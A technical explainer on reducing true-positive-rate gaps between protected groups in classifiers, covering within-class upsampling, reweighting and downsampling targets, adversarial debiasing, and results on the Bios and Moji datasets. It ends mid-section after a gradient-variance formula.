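# Balancing Protected Groups Within Each Class by Upsampling, and Combining It with Adversarial Debiasing

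## Unequal errors within a class, and two places to intervene

Within-class balancing and adversarial debiasing are two methods for reducing differences in a classifier's error rates between groups of people. A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a text or a photograph, one label from a fixed set. It learns from correctly labeled examples, picking up any patterns that help predict the label, including some that relate to who a person is rather than what the label means. If most nurses in the examples are women, words associated with women become evidence for "nurse", and the classifier will tend to miss male nurses more often than female ones.

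Occupation prediction is the usual example. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Bias in Bios*, trained classifiers to predict a person's occupation from a short online biography. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in their test data. Their simplest classifier, which uses only the set of words in a biography, correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified. A recruiter who used its output as a list of candidates would start from a list more male than the profession. In occupations where men are the minority, the classifier correctly identified men less often than women. Nursing is one such occupation. Han, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Evaluation of Predictive Fairness*, counted 11,189 women among the 12,316 nurses (90.8%) in their copy of the training data.

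A *protected attribute* is a trait, such as gender or race, on which a model's errors should not depend. People who share a value of that trait form a *protected group*. The *class* is the answer the model should predict, here an occupation. A *subgroup* is all examples that share both a class and a protected group, such as male nurses. *Skew*, which some papers call stereotyping, is statistical dependence between class and protected group in the data.

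Deleting the protected attribute from the input does not remove the problem. De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names, gendered pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from the biographies. The differences between men and women shrank and accuracy hardly changed, but large differences remained in some occupations. A separate classifier could still guess the person's gender from the stripped text 68.2% of the time, on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation. The text still contained words such as "husband" and "mother", along with many weaker clues.

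### The true positive rate gap

The *true positive rate* (TPR) of a class is the share of its members whom the classifier correctly recognises. The *TPR gap* is the difference in that share between two protected groups. Write $Y$ for the true class, $\hat{Y}$ for the predicted class and $G$ for the group. For a class $y$ the gap is then

$$\text{Gap}_y = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y,\, G=\text{women}) - P(\hat{Y}=y \mid Y=y,\, G=\text{men}).$$

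Here is a made-up test set with two classes and 2,000 people:

| Class | Group | People | Correct predictions | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Women | 900 | 810 | 0.90 |
| Nurse | Men | 100 | 70 | 0.70 |
| Surgeon | Women | 150 | 75 | 0.50 |
| Surgeon | Men | 850 | 680 | 0.80 |

The gap is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20 for nurses and 0.50 − 0.80 = −0.30 for surgeons. The overall accuracy of 82% doesn't show either gap. Even the 88% recognition rate for all nurses mostly reflects the women, who make up nine tenths of the class.

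With many classes, researchers usually condense the gaps into one number. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, used the root mean square (RMS) over the set of classes $C$:

$$\text{Gap}^{\text{RMS}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y \in C} \text{Gap}_y^{\,2}}.$$

For the table this gives √((0.04 + 0.09)/2), or about 0.25. A plain average would give −0.05, because the two gaps have opposite signs and nearly cancel. Squaring also gives large gaps more weight. Every class counts equally regardless of size, which makes the result sensitive to small subgroups. Han and colleagues' training data contain 88 female rappers, which implies about 34 in the test set, so one biography changes the TPR by about three percentage points.

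Gaps are safest to compare within one paper because papers compute them differently. Shen, Li and colleagues (2022) criticize this inconsistency in *fairlib*, a software library for this kind of experiment. In *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, for example, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022) add up the distances between each group's TPR and the TPR of the whole class. With two groups, this sum equals the ordinary gap because the overall TPR lies between the two groups' rates, but with four groups it can be far larger. On biographies, their classifier without debiasing has a gap of 44 points across four groups formed from gender and economic status. They had earlier measured a gap of 16 points between men and women in *Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021).

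### Three fairness criteria

The TPR gap measures departure from one particular idea of fairness, and there are others. *Demographic parity* requires that every group receive a given prediction equally often. For any two groups $a$ and $b$,

$$P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=y \mid G=b).$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to this criterion. First, a lender could satisfy it by approving creditworthy applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the approval rates match. This can happen unintentionally when the lender has little data on one group. Second, the criterion rules out a perfect classifier when groups differ in how often they belong to a class. In the table above, a classifier that made no errors would predict "nurse" for 86% of the women and 11% of the men, which violates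 the criterion.

Hardt and colleagues proposed to compare only people whose true class is the same. *Equal opportunity* applies this to the advantaged outcome, such as repaying a loan and therefore deserving one. With 1 standing for that outcome, it requires

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1,\, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1,\, G=b),$$

which is a TPR gap of zero. *Equalized odds* is stricter. It requires the prediction to be independent of the group within every true class, so that the rates of wrong answers match as well:

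$$P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y=y,\, G=a) = P(\hat{Y}=k \mid Y=y,\, G=b) \quad \text{for all } k \text{ and } y.$$

A perfect classifier satisfies both.

Occupation prediction has no single advantaged class, so researchers require equal TPRs in every class. Han, Baldwin and Cohn treat this as equivalent to equalized odds. That is true if the only classes are nurse and surgeon, because every misclassified nurse is labeled a surgeon. But with 28 classes, a classifier could misclassify equal shares of male and female nurses while labeling the men physicians and the women teachers. It would have no TPR gap for nurses but would still violate equalized odds.

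### The Moji and Bios datasets

Much of the evidence on balancing and adversarial debiasing in text classification comes from two datasets. De-Arteaga and colleagues built the first, *Bios*, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. The occupation in that first sentence is the class, and the classifier sees only the rest of the biography. They inferred gender from the pronouns. The dataset has 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, ranging from 1,406 rappers to 118,400 professors. Later copies are slightly smaller because some web pages have disappeared.

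The researchers set aside a quarter of each occupation for testing, so the test set is about as skewed as the training set. A classifier can therefore gain test accuracy by treating gender as evidence about occupation.

*Moji* consists of tweets, and the task is to tell happy ones from sad ones. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, labeled the tweets by whether they contained a positive or a negative emoji, then deleted the emojis from the text. The labels are noisy. When Elazar and Goldberg read through their classifier's errors, they found that many of the tweets were ambiguous.

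The protected attribute in Moji is dialect, African-American English or Standard American English. Its training set has 100,000 tweets with a deliberate skew:

| | African-American English | Standard American English |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 40% | 10% |
| Sad | 10% | 40% |

Each dialect and each sentiment makes up half of the data, so only the combinations of dialect and sentiment are uneven. The test set of 8,000 tweets has equal numbers in all four subgroups. Here, unlike in Bios, a classifier that uses dialect to predict sentiment loses accuracy.

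Researchers can vary the skew in such data because it is artificial. Ravfogel and colleagues raised the share of African-American English from 50% to 80% among happy tweets and lowered it from 50% to 20% among sad ones. This widened the TPR gap of an ordinary classifier from 0.19 to 0.45. Skew accounts for much of the gap but not all of it, since the gap was still 0.19 when the groups were equal in both classes.

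Both protected attributes are simplifications. De-Arteaga and colleagues say their gender labels are probably self-identified, since people often write their own biographies in the third person, but they could not confirm who wrote each one. They also acknowledge that using two categories erases people who fit neither. *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) compares biographies by their sets of pronouns, which is closer to what the data contain.

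The dialect labels are tied less directly to the people they describe. They come from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016), which matched 59.2 million tweets to the census areas they were sent from, then used a statistical model to infer dialect from the racial make-up of those areas and the words in the tweets. Elazar and Goldberg kept the tweets for which the model was more than 80% confident and used dialect as a proxy for race. Blodgett and colleagues had warned that not all African Americans speak the dialect and that not all its speakers are African American. *Balancing out Bias* describes the attributes in its experiments as self-identified, which is wrong for Moji.

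The labelling method also affects how to interpret results on Moji. Because the label depends partly on the words of the tweet, those words predict it unusually well, and Elazar and Goldberg call the data an extreme case. An author's actual race might be harder to detect in a text and easier to hide.

### Changing the data or changing the model

Data balancing acts before or during the selection of training examples. In Bios, 1,127 of the 12,316 nurses are men. *Upsampling* draws each man's biography about ten times, so that the men match the women in number. *Downsampling* discards about 10,000 of the women's biographies. *Reweighting* keeps every example once and multiplies its loss, the penalty for a wrong prediction, by a factor that depends on the subgroup. Once every occupation is balanced in one of these ways, gender no longer helps to predict whether someone is a nurse. The biographies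 are unchanged, so they still contain clues to gender.

Adversarial debiasing changes what the model computes from the training data but leaves the skew in the data as it is. A neural network first turns the text into a *representation*, a list of numbers from which its last layers predict the class. During training, a second classifier, the *adversary*, predicts the protected attribute from the same representation. Each update adjusts the main network to improve its predictions and worsen the adversary's. The *adversary weight*, or lambda, sets how much worsening the adversary's predictions counts in these updates. Developers discard the adversary after training. If the method works, the representation carries little information about gender.

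Balancing is the older approach. Kamiran and Calders (2012), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, studied problems with two classes and two groups, such as hiring decisions about men and women. They divided the data into the four subgroups, enlarged two of them by duplicating examples, and shrank the other two by removing examples. They chose the examples either at random or by starting with borderline cases, those closest to a preliminary model's decision boundary. For learning methods that accept weighted examples, they proposed weighting the examples instead, which they called reweighing.

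Kamiran and Calders aimed at demographic parity. They measured discrimination as the difference between the groups' rates of favourable decisions, and chose subgroup sizes that made this difference zero in the training data, which is not the same as giving every group an equal share of each class. They found that the borderline version reduced discrimination on unmodified test data with little loss of accuracy.

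The adversarial approach appeared a few years later, in early papers such as *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (2015). Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell presented a general version in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (2018), which developers can adapt to several fairness criteria, and tried it on word analogies and on predicting income from census data. According to *Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Adversarial Learning* (2022), their method substantially reduced bias in the income task.

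Elazar and Goldberg applied the idea to tweets in the same year and tested the result more strictly. Their training data had equal numbers in all subgroups. Without an adversary, a new classifier could recover the dialect label from the sentiment model's representations 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then trained with an adversary until its accuracy fell to 49.0%, close to chance. But another classifier of the same design, trained on the finished representations, reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Information that a new classifier can recover in this way is called *leakage*. The adversary had removed some of it, but the adversary's own accuracy was a poor measure of how much remained.

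## Choosing what to balance and computing the sampling rates

Balancing starts with a count of the training examples in every subgroup and a decision about what those counts should be instead. Write $n$ for the number of training examples, $n_y$ for the number in class $y$, $n_g$ for the number in group $g$, and $n_{y,g}$ for the number in the subgroup that shares both. $|C|$ and $|G|$ are the numbers of classes and groups. The weight of an example is the share its subgroup should have, divided by the share it has now:

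$$w(y,g) = \frac{\text{target share of the subgroup}}{n_{y,g}/n}.$$

A developer can multiply each example's loss by its weight, or draw examples with probability proportional to their weights. In $n$ draws with replacement, an example with a weight of 2 comes up twice on average.

### Five balancing targets

| Target | Group shares within a class | Class sizes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal groups overall | Still differ between classes | Shift slightly | $\frac{n}{\lvert G\rvert\, n_g}$ |
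| Within-class balance | Equal | Unchanged | $\frac{n_y}{\lvert G\rvert\, n_{y,g}}$ |
| Joint balance | Equal | Equal | $\frac{n}{\lvert C\rvert\,\lvert G\rvert\, n_{y,g}}$ |
| Advantaged class only | Equal in that class, unchanged elsewhere | Unchanged | $\frac{n_y}{\lvert G\rvert\, n_{y,g}}$ in that class, 1 elsewhere |
| Kamiran and Calders' reweighing | Same as in the whole dataset | Unchanged | $\frac{n_y\, n_g}{n\, n_{y,g}}$ |

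*Equal groups overall* gives men and women the same total weight across the dataset. This helps when a group is rare in every class, but it doesn't correct skew within classes because the weights ignore class. Men account for 53.9% of the Bios training examples, so each man's biography gets a weight of 0.93 and each woman's gets 1.08. This raises women's share of surgeons from 14.8% to 16.9%, but also raises their share of nurses from 90.8% to 92.1%. The target changes nothing on Moji because the two dialects are already equally common there.

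Equalising only the classes fails in the same way. Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, trained models to predict whether readers found an Amazon review helpful. They created two artificial groups by altering common words, so that "the" became "thexxxx" in one group and "theyyyy" in the other, and made one group more common among the helpful reviews. They tested the models on reviews without this skew. A model trained with equal classes classified only 9% of its worst subgroup correctly. Worst-subgroup accuracy rose to 40% when the researchers also removed the skew from the training data.

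*Within-class balance* makes the groups equal in every class. Han, Baldwin and Cohn justify it by linking the training loss to the TPR. The usual loss for an example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Its average over male nurses tends to fall as the model recognises more of them, so it can stand in for their TPR. In the unbalanced data, women contribute ten times as many terms to the nurses' loss as men do, and the model gains most by recognising women. Balancing gives the two averages equal weight:

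$$L_{\text{nurse}} = \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{nurse, men}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L_{\text{nurse, women}}.$$

This formula does not force the two averages to be equal. Average losses of 0.2 and 0.6 give the same total as 0.4 and 0.4, so a TPR gap can remain after perfect balancing.

*Joint balance* also makes the classes equal in size, which matters when one class is very rare. *Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025) used 900,000 synthetic bank records, 1.1% of them fraudulent. Logistic regression and random forests detected almost no fraud when trained on the unmodified records. Joint balance raises the share of fraudulent records to half, whereas within-class balance would leave it unchanged.

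Making classes equal in size does less to reduce differences between groups. Han and colleagues varied the share of happy tweets in Moji from 20% to 80% while keeping the dialects equal within each class. The TPR gap stayed between about 10 and 18 points for all the methods they tried, including training without debiasing. Equal class sizes in training can also reduce accuracy if class sizes differ when the model is used, because the model learns to predict rare classes too often. When they gradually moved the Bios training data towards joint balance, overall accuracy did not improve, since the test set kept its natural class sizes.

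Balancing *the advantaged class only* matches the original form of equal opportunity. For loans, a developer would equalise the groups among people who repay and leave the defaulters unchanged. This can introduce skew, because if a group makes up 20% of both repayers and defaulters, raising its share to 50% among repayers alone makes group membership evidence of repayment. If every class counts as advantaged, as in occupation prediction, the developer would balance the groups within every class.

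*Reweighing* gives each subgroup the size it would have if class and group were independent. Each example in class $y$ and group $g$ gets the weight $p(y)\,p(g)/p(y,g)$. Kamiran and Calders illustrate it with ten job applicants, five men and five women. Four of the men and two of the women were hired. If hiring were independent of sex, three of each would have been hired, so each hired woman gets a weight of 3/2 = 1.5 and each hired man 3/4 = 0.75. The one rejected man gets a weight of 2, and the three rejected women get 0.67 each. The weighted hiring rate is then 60% for both sexes. The open-source fairness toolkit AIF360 includes this method. Schrouff and colleagues use the same formula but call it joint balancing, a name other papers use only for making subgroup sizes equal.

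### Why the split need not be 50/50

Class and group are independent whenever each group has the same share in every class. Suppose men made up 30% of the people in every occupation. They would also make up 30% of the whole dataset, and knowing that someone was a man would not change the probability of any occupation. A 50/50 split in every class is therefore sufficient to remove the skew, but not necessary.

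For any set of group shares $q_g$ that add up to 1, the weight that removes the skew and keeps the class sizes is

$$w(y,g) = \frac{q_g\, n_y}{n_{y,g}}.$$

Setting $q_g = 1/|G|$ gives within-class balance, and setting $q_g = n_g/n$ gives reweighing. The two are almost the same on Bios, where the groups are close to equal overall, and identical on Moji.

They differ much more when one group is small. In Yalcin and colleagues' training data, customers aged 50 or over account for 4.3% of the records. About 3.5% of their records are fraudulent, compared with 1.0% for younger customers. The weights for the older customers are:

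| | Honest | Fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class balance | 12.0 | 3.7 |
| Reweighing | 1.02 | 0.32 |

Within-class balance puts half of the total weight on older customers' records, which are 4.3% of the data, so the model depends heavily on them. This may help if those records need different treatment from younger customers' records, but it also amplifies any errors in them. Reweighing leaves the older customers' total weight unchanged.

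Under both methods, a fraudulent record from an older customer counts about 0.31 times as much as an honest one. The ratio is the same because $q_g$ cancels out. The group share determines how much a group counts in total, and removing the skew sets the balance between classes within the group.

That second effect can harm a group in which the class is more common. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, studied it with simulated data and Kamiran and Calders' weights. Their classifiers received the group as an input. For a correctly specified logistic regression with enough data, the weights shift the log-odds of the class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by

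$$\log\frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)} - \log\frac{P(Y=1 \mid G=g)}{P(Y=0 \mid G=g)}.$$

The model therefore predicts the class less often for a group in which that class is more common than average. The shift is largest for a small group, because the larger group contributes most to the average.

In one test, a group making up 20% of the data had a condition rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. Adding weights raised the share of the small group's cases that logistic regression missed from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. The TPR gap narrowed from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three quarters of that change came from missing more cases in the small group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points. The small group's miss rate also rose with each of the five other classifiers the researchers tested.

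A 50/50 split would produce the same shift in this logistic regression, because the ratio between the class weights inside each group is the same. It is less clear how far the result applies to text, because the other inputs in the simulation carried no information about the group, whereas biographies are full of clues to gender. The simulated labels were also accurate. In real data, if doctors underdiagnose a condition in one group, that group's recorded rate is too low, and raising its predictions may correct an error.

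### Sampling rates for three Bios occupations

If upsampling matches the smaller group in each class to the larger one, the number of copies of each example in the smaller group is the larger count divided by the smaller. The table compares this rule with three of the weights above, using Han and colleagues' counts for the Bios training set.

| Occupation | Group | Biographies | Copies to match the larger group | Within-class weight | Reweighing weight | Joint weight |
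|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Men | 1,127 | 9.93 | 5.46 | 5.89 | 4.08 |
| Nurse | Women | 11,189 | 1 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Surgeon | Men | 7,521 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Surgeon | Women | 1,308 | 5.75 | 3.38 | 3.11 | 3.52 |
| Professor | Men | 42,130 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| Professor | Women | 34,618 | 1.22 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 0.13 |

Matching the larger group enlarges skewed classes more than balanced ones. The nurse class grows by 82%, from 12,316 to 22,378 examples, while the professor class grows by only 10%. Nurses therefore rise from 4.8% of the training data to 6.9%, and professors fall from 29.8% to 26.1%. The model then learns to predict "nurse" more readily than the real frequencies justify.

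The within-class weight $n_y/(|G|\,n_{y,g})$ prevents this. For male nurses it is 12,316/(2 × 1,127) = 5.46, and for female nurses 12,316/(2 × 11,189) = 0.55. Each group then has a total weight of 6,158, half the original size of the class. A male nurse counts 9.93 times as much as a female nurse, as under the simpler rule, but the total weight of the class stays at 12,316.

Joint balance gives professors the lowest weights, between 0.11 and 0.13, because their class is far larger than average. It gives the highest weight, 52, to each of the 88 female rappers.

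### How the target affects the amount of data

Loss weights leave the number of examples at 257,478 whatever the target. When developers repeat or discard examples instead, the size of the dataset depends heavily on the target:

| Method | Examples |
|---|---|
| Upsample to the larger group in each class | 322,798 |
| Upsample within classes, keeping class shares and every example | about 478,000 |
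| Upsample to joint balance | 2,359,280 |
| Downsample to the smaller group in each class | 192,158 |
| Downsample within classes, keeping class shares | about 37,000 |
| Downsample to joint balance | 4,928 |

Joint upsampling increases all 56 subgroups to the size of the largest, the 42,130 male professors. Each female rapper's biography then appears about 479 times, which may lead the model to memorise it. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) attributes a collapse in accuracy on the worst subgroup to this kind of overfitting. Joint downsampling instead cuts every subgroup to 88 examples, the number available for female rappers.

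Downsampling within classes removes only a quarter of the data if the class shares are allowed to change. Keeping the shares fixed removes much more, because the most skewed class limits the size of all the others. Only 183 of the 2,567 dietitians are men, so a balanced set can contain at most 366 dietitians, or 14.3% of the original class. To keep the class shares, every other occupation must also shrink to 14.3% of its size. The number of professors falls from 76,748 to about 10,900, although their groups were already nearly equal. A developer can avoid discarding this much data by downsampling each class separately and then weighting the training loss to restore the class shares.

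### Comparing the targets on Bios

Han, Baldwin and Cohn tested three balancing targets on Bios, each with loss weights and with downsampling. They trained a small network on fixed representations from BERT, a pretrained language model. When they downsampled to balance protected groups within each class, they kept each class's share of the data the same. The gap is the root mean square true positive rate (TPR) gap, in percentage points, and each result is the average of five runs.

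| Method | Target | Examples | Accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | | 257,000 | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| Reweighting | Equal groups overall | 257,000 | 82.3 | 15.6 |
| Reweighting | Within-class balance | 257,000 | 75.7 | 13.9 |
| Reweighting | Joint balance | 257,000 | 74.7 | 7.4 |
| Downsampling | Equal groups overall | 237,000 | 82.1 | 15.9 |
| Downsampling | Within-class balance | 37,000 | 79.4 | 9.7 |
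| Downsampling | Joint balance | 5,000 | 66.1 | 10.9 |

Making the groups equal in size overall made almost no difference, as expected with weights so close to 1 (0.93 and 1.08). How the other two targets compare depends on the method. With downsampling, within-class balance was fairer and far more accurate than joint balance, which left about one seventh as much data. With reweighting, joint balance was one point less accurate than within-class balance, but its gap was about half as large.

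The paper's main comparison doesn't show this reversal because it compares the downsampled version of within-class balance with reweighted versions of the other targets. Within-class balance comes out best in that comparison. The paper also combines accuracy and fairness into a single distance from the best achievable result, where lower is better. Reweighted within-class balance scored 0.107, worse than the 0.093 for no balancing.

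Reweighting did much worse than downsampling, which is surprising because both aim at the same distribution and reweighting keeps seven times as much data. The difference probably comes from training. The researchers tuned the methods separately, and their reweighted Bios models used a learning rate about 30 times lower than the downsampled ones. The results show that within-class balance can reduce the gap substantially while lowering accuracy by about three points. They don't show which target is best, and they provide no direct evidence about upsampling, which the researchers did not test.

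*Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports a second comparison on Bios. Without balancing, accuracy was 82.2% and the fairness gap was 16.7 points. Downsampling within classes gave 78.5% accuracy and a 9.2-point gap, while reweighting to joint balance gave 76.2% and 8.6 points. The gaps for the two targets were much closer here than those of the reweighted models in the earlier experiment.

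Shen and colleagues also report macro F1, which combines precision and recall and counts every occupation equally, however rare. Joint reweighting scored 69.2, slightly better than the 67.7 for within-class downsampling, which is consistent with joint reweighting's emphasis on rare classes. But the model without balancing scored 76.0, so equal class sizes did not improve average performance across occupations on these data.

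FairBatch, a third method in the comparison, adjusts the sampling rates during training according to the current TPR gaps instead of fixing them in advance. It reached 81.8% accuracy, a TPR gap of 10.8 points and a macro F1 of 75.1, so it removed about a third of the gap with almost no loss in performance. This suggests that counts alone are a crude guide to sampling rates, since a rule based on them repeats male nurses ten times whether the model misclassifies many of them or only a few.

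### Going past equality

If a gap remains when the groups are equal, a developer can continue in the same direction until the former minority is the majority. Han and colleagues control this with a single number, $\alpha$. The share of group $g$ in class $y$ becomes

$$(1-\alpha)\,\frac{n_{y,g}}{n_y} + \frac{\alpha}{|G|}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the data are unchanged, at $\alpha = 1$ the groups are equal in size, and larger values reverse the skew. For nurses, women's share goes from about 90% at $\alpha = 0$ to 50% at $\alpha = 1$ and 10% at $\alpha = 2$.

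Han, Baldwin and Cohn tried this on Moji. They varied the share of African-American English among happy tweets from the original 0.8 down to 0.2 and changed the sad tweets to mirror it. The best results came at 0.4, which corresponds to $\alpha = 1.33$:

| Share of African-American English among happy tweets | Downsampling: accuracy (%) | Gap | Reweighting: accuracy (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
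| 0.5 | 71.9 | 23.2 | 74.0 | 21.5 |
| 0.4 | 71.7 | 11.8 | 74.5 | 11.3 |

The gap fell by about half with both methods, and accuracy barely changed. Since a small reversed skew reduced the gap, the model trained on equal groups must still have erred in the direction of the original skew. One possible cause is DeepMoji, the pretrained network that supplied the representations. Its developers had trained it on 1.2 billion tweets, and the researchers did not adjust it, so balancing the 100,000 training tweets could not remove any associations DeepMoji had learned.

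The size of the improvement is uncertain. The paper calls the experiment preliminary and reports the share that did best on the test set, which biases the comparison in that share's favour. Its gaps at 0.5 were also unusually large. Shen and colleagues measured gaps of about 15 points with equal groups, at a higher accuracy of 76%, using the same dataset and DeepMoji representations. Better training might therefore have reduced the gaps by much of the amount that moving to 0.4 did. The direction of the effect has more support, because Han and colleagues also found that a model without any other debiasing was fairer at 0.4 than at 0.5.

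When Han and colleagues increased $\alpha$ further on Bios, from 1 to 2 under joint balance, the plain model became much less fair. This change also reversed the class sizes, making common occupations rare, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the group shares. The best share can also depend on the model. Han, Baldwin and Cohn repeated the Moji test with a network that receives the author's dialect as an input, and the 0.4 share did not help because the network learned the reversed skew.

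Schrouff and colleagues identify two further reasons why equal shares may not be enough. They trained models to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, with the color of a noisy strip at the top of each image standing in for the protected group. In the basic version, balancing raised accuracy on the worst subgroup from 38% to 84%. They then added a green cross whose position was also related to the digit. Balancing digit and color left the cross as a misleading clue, and accuracy was only 56% on the worst subgroup, compared with 65% overall. In another version, the strip's color depended on both the digit and the group. Color still helped to predict the digit after balancing, and accuracy on the worst subgroup was zero. Changing the group share would not fix either problem, because the clue that causes it is not the group itself.

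Equal group sizes have no special status in theory either. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) analyses a single predictor fitted to data from two groups and concludes that sampling the groups in equal numbers is a different goal from exposing them equally to estimation error. Examples from one group can improve predictions for both, and the same error in the fitted model can hurt one group more than the other. In experiments, *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) found that balanced sampling did not necessarily make models fairer than uniform sampling.

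It therefore makes sense to tune the group share, starting from equality. Yalcin and colleagues use a grid search, training models with many combinations of group share and class share and keeping the combinations that no other beats on both fairness and accuracy. Their fairness measure compares how often each group receives the unfavourable prediction, which is closer to demographic parity than to equal opportunity, so a developer concerned with TPR gaps would need a different measure. The search should use validation data, separate from the final test set. A single value of $\alpha$ may also not suit all 28 occupations, since it could reverse the gap for nurses while leaving one for surgeons.

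## Producing the balanced data and training on it

Once a developer has chosen a target and computed the weights $w(y,g)$, upsampling can begin. The pseudocode below shows the steps for within-class balance:

```
train, validation, test = split(data)     # keep each person's examples together
n = number of examples in train

for each class y and group g:
    w[y, g] = count(train, y) / (number_of_groups * count(train, y, g))
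for each example i in train:
    p[i] = w[y_i, g_i] / n                # these add up to 1

repeat:
    batch = B draws from train with probabilities p, with replacement
    update the model on the average loss of the batch
    at intervals, measure every subgroup's accuracy on validation
until the validation result stops improving

measure the chosen model on test
```

With the Bios counts, a batch of 512 examples contains about 12 male and 12 female nurses on average, compared with 2 and 22 without balancing. Over $n$ draws, each male nurse's biography appears about 5.5 times. About 58% of the female nurses' biographies don't appear, but the next $n$ draws omit different ones, so the model eventually trains on nearly all of them.

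### Splitting before resampling

Upsampling before splitting the data puts copies of the same example in both the training and test sets. If developers repeat each male nurse's biography ten times and then send a random quarter of the data to the test set, more than 99.9% of the male nurses' test biographies will have an identical copy in the training data, so the model can classify them from memory. Most of the female nurses' biographies appear only once, so memorization doesn't help the model classify those in the test set. The measured TPR gap would shrink even if the model were no fairer to new people.

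Different texts about the same person can cause a milder version of this problem, so *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), a software library for testing text classifiers, keeps all examples from one person in the same part of the data.

The validation and test sets should keep their natural proportions, because some measures, such as precision, depend heavily on them. Yalcin and colleagues say they resampled only their training data and left 1.1% fraud in the test set. Yet they report that a logistic regression trained with joint balance detected 76% of fraud with 76% accuracy and 77% precision (the share of fraud alerts that were correct). With 1.1% fraud, the same detection rate and accuracy would give a precision of only about 3%. The published figures fit a test set that is half fraud, and they make the classifier look far more useful than it would be in a bank.

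A subgroup's TPR does not depend on its share of the test set, so developers can measure the gap without rebalancing that set. They do need group labels in the validation set, however. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) chose among trained models by validation accuracy on the worst subgroup. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-subgroup test accuracy fell by 17.2 points for upsampling and 10.4 points for downsampling.

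### Four ways to balance the data

Upsampling, downsampling and reweighting can all aim at the same target. Creating synthetic examples is a fourth option.

| Method | Examples used | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Upsampling | All, some many times | The model may memorise the repeated examples |
| Downsampling | A balanced subset | Discards information about large subgroups |
| Reweighting | All, equally often | Small subgroups appear rarely but cause large updates |
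| Synthetic examples | All, plus new ones | The new examples may be unrealistic |

Downsampling is the fastest to train. In Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, a pass through the training data took 5 minutes with downsampling and 33 minutes with upsampling. They chose the subset once, before training. A developer could instead draw a new subset for every pass, which would eventually use all the data. But each pass would include the entire smallest subgroup and only a new sample of the others, so the smallest subgroup's examples would again repeat more often than the rest.

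SMOTE, the best-known method for creating synthetic examples, interpolates between real ones. It takes a record $x$ from a small subgroup, finds a similar record $x'$, and creates

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + u\,(x' - x), \qquad 0 \le u \le 1.$$

With $u = 0.3$, a 40-year-old and a 50-year-old customer produce a synthetic 43-year-old, and the other numeric features shift by the same fraction. Heidarpour Shahrezaei, Loughran and Mc Daid compared nine variants on ten tabular datasets in *Mitigating Algorithmic Bias Through Sampling*. In one test, which predicted income from census records with race as the protected attribute, the TPR gap was −13 points without balancing. When they picked the starting records at random, the gap became +2 points and accuracy stayed at 82%. When they picked records near the decision boundary, the gap became +19 points, so the bias reversed and grew. All nine variants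 create synthetic records, so differences between them reflect subgroup sizes and the choice of starting records rather than interpolation.

Interpolation suits tables of numbers better than text, because two biographies have no natural midpoint. Developers can instead interpolate between the texts' representations or change the words. Earlier researchers had swapped gendered words to balance data for coreference resolution, the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, but Han and colleagues considered that approach not directly applicable to Moji and Bios. A language model could write new biographies of male nurses, and an image generator could produce new photographs of them. These would be more varied than copies, but they could reproduce the generator's stereotypes about male nurses.

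### The same average gradient, but different variance

Upsampling and reweighting change the model in the same way on average. Training adjusts the model using the gradient of the loss, $\nabla \ell_i$ for example $i$, which gives the direction and size of the adjustment. Reweighting draws every example with probability $1/n$ and multiplies its gradient by $w_i$. Upsampling draws the example with probability $w_i/n$ and leaves the gradient alone. The expected gradients are equal:

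$$\sum_i \frac{1}{n}\,\bigl(w_i \nabla \ell_i\bigr) \;=\; \sum_i \frac{w_i}{n}\,\nabla \ell_i .$$

This equality is a case of importance sampling, a standard statistical technique that Byrd and Lipton (2018) examine in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*

The variances differ, however. The expected squared length of a single gradient is $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i^2 \lVert\nabla \ell_i\rVert^2$ with reweighting and $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i \lVert\nabla \ell_i\rVert^2$ with upsampling. Since the means are equal, subtracting one expression from the other gives the difference in variance:

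$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,(w_i - 1)\,\lVert\nabla \ell_i\rVert^2 .$$

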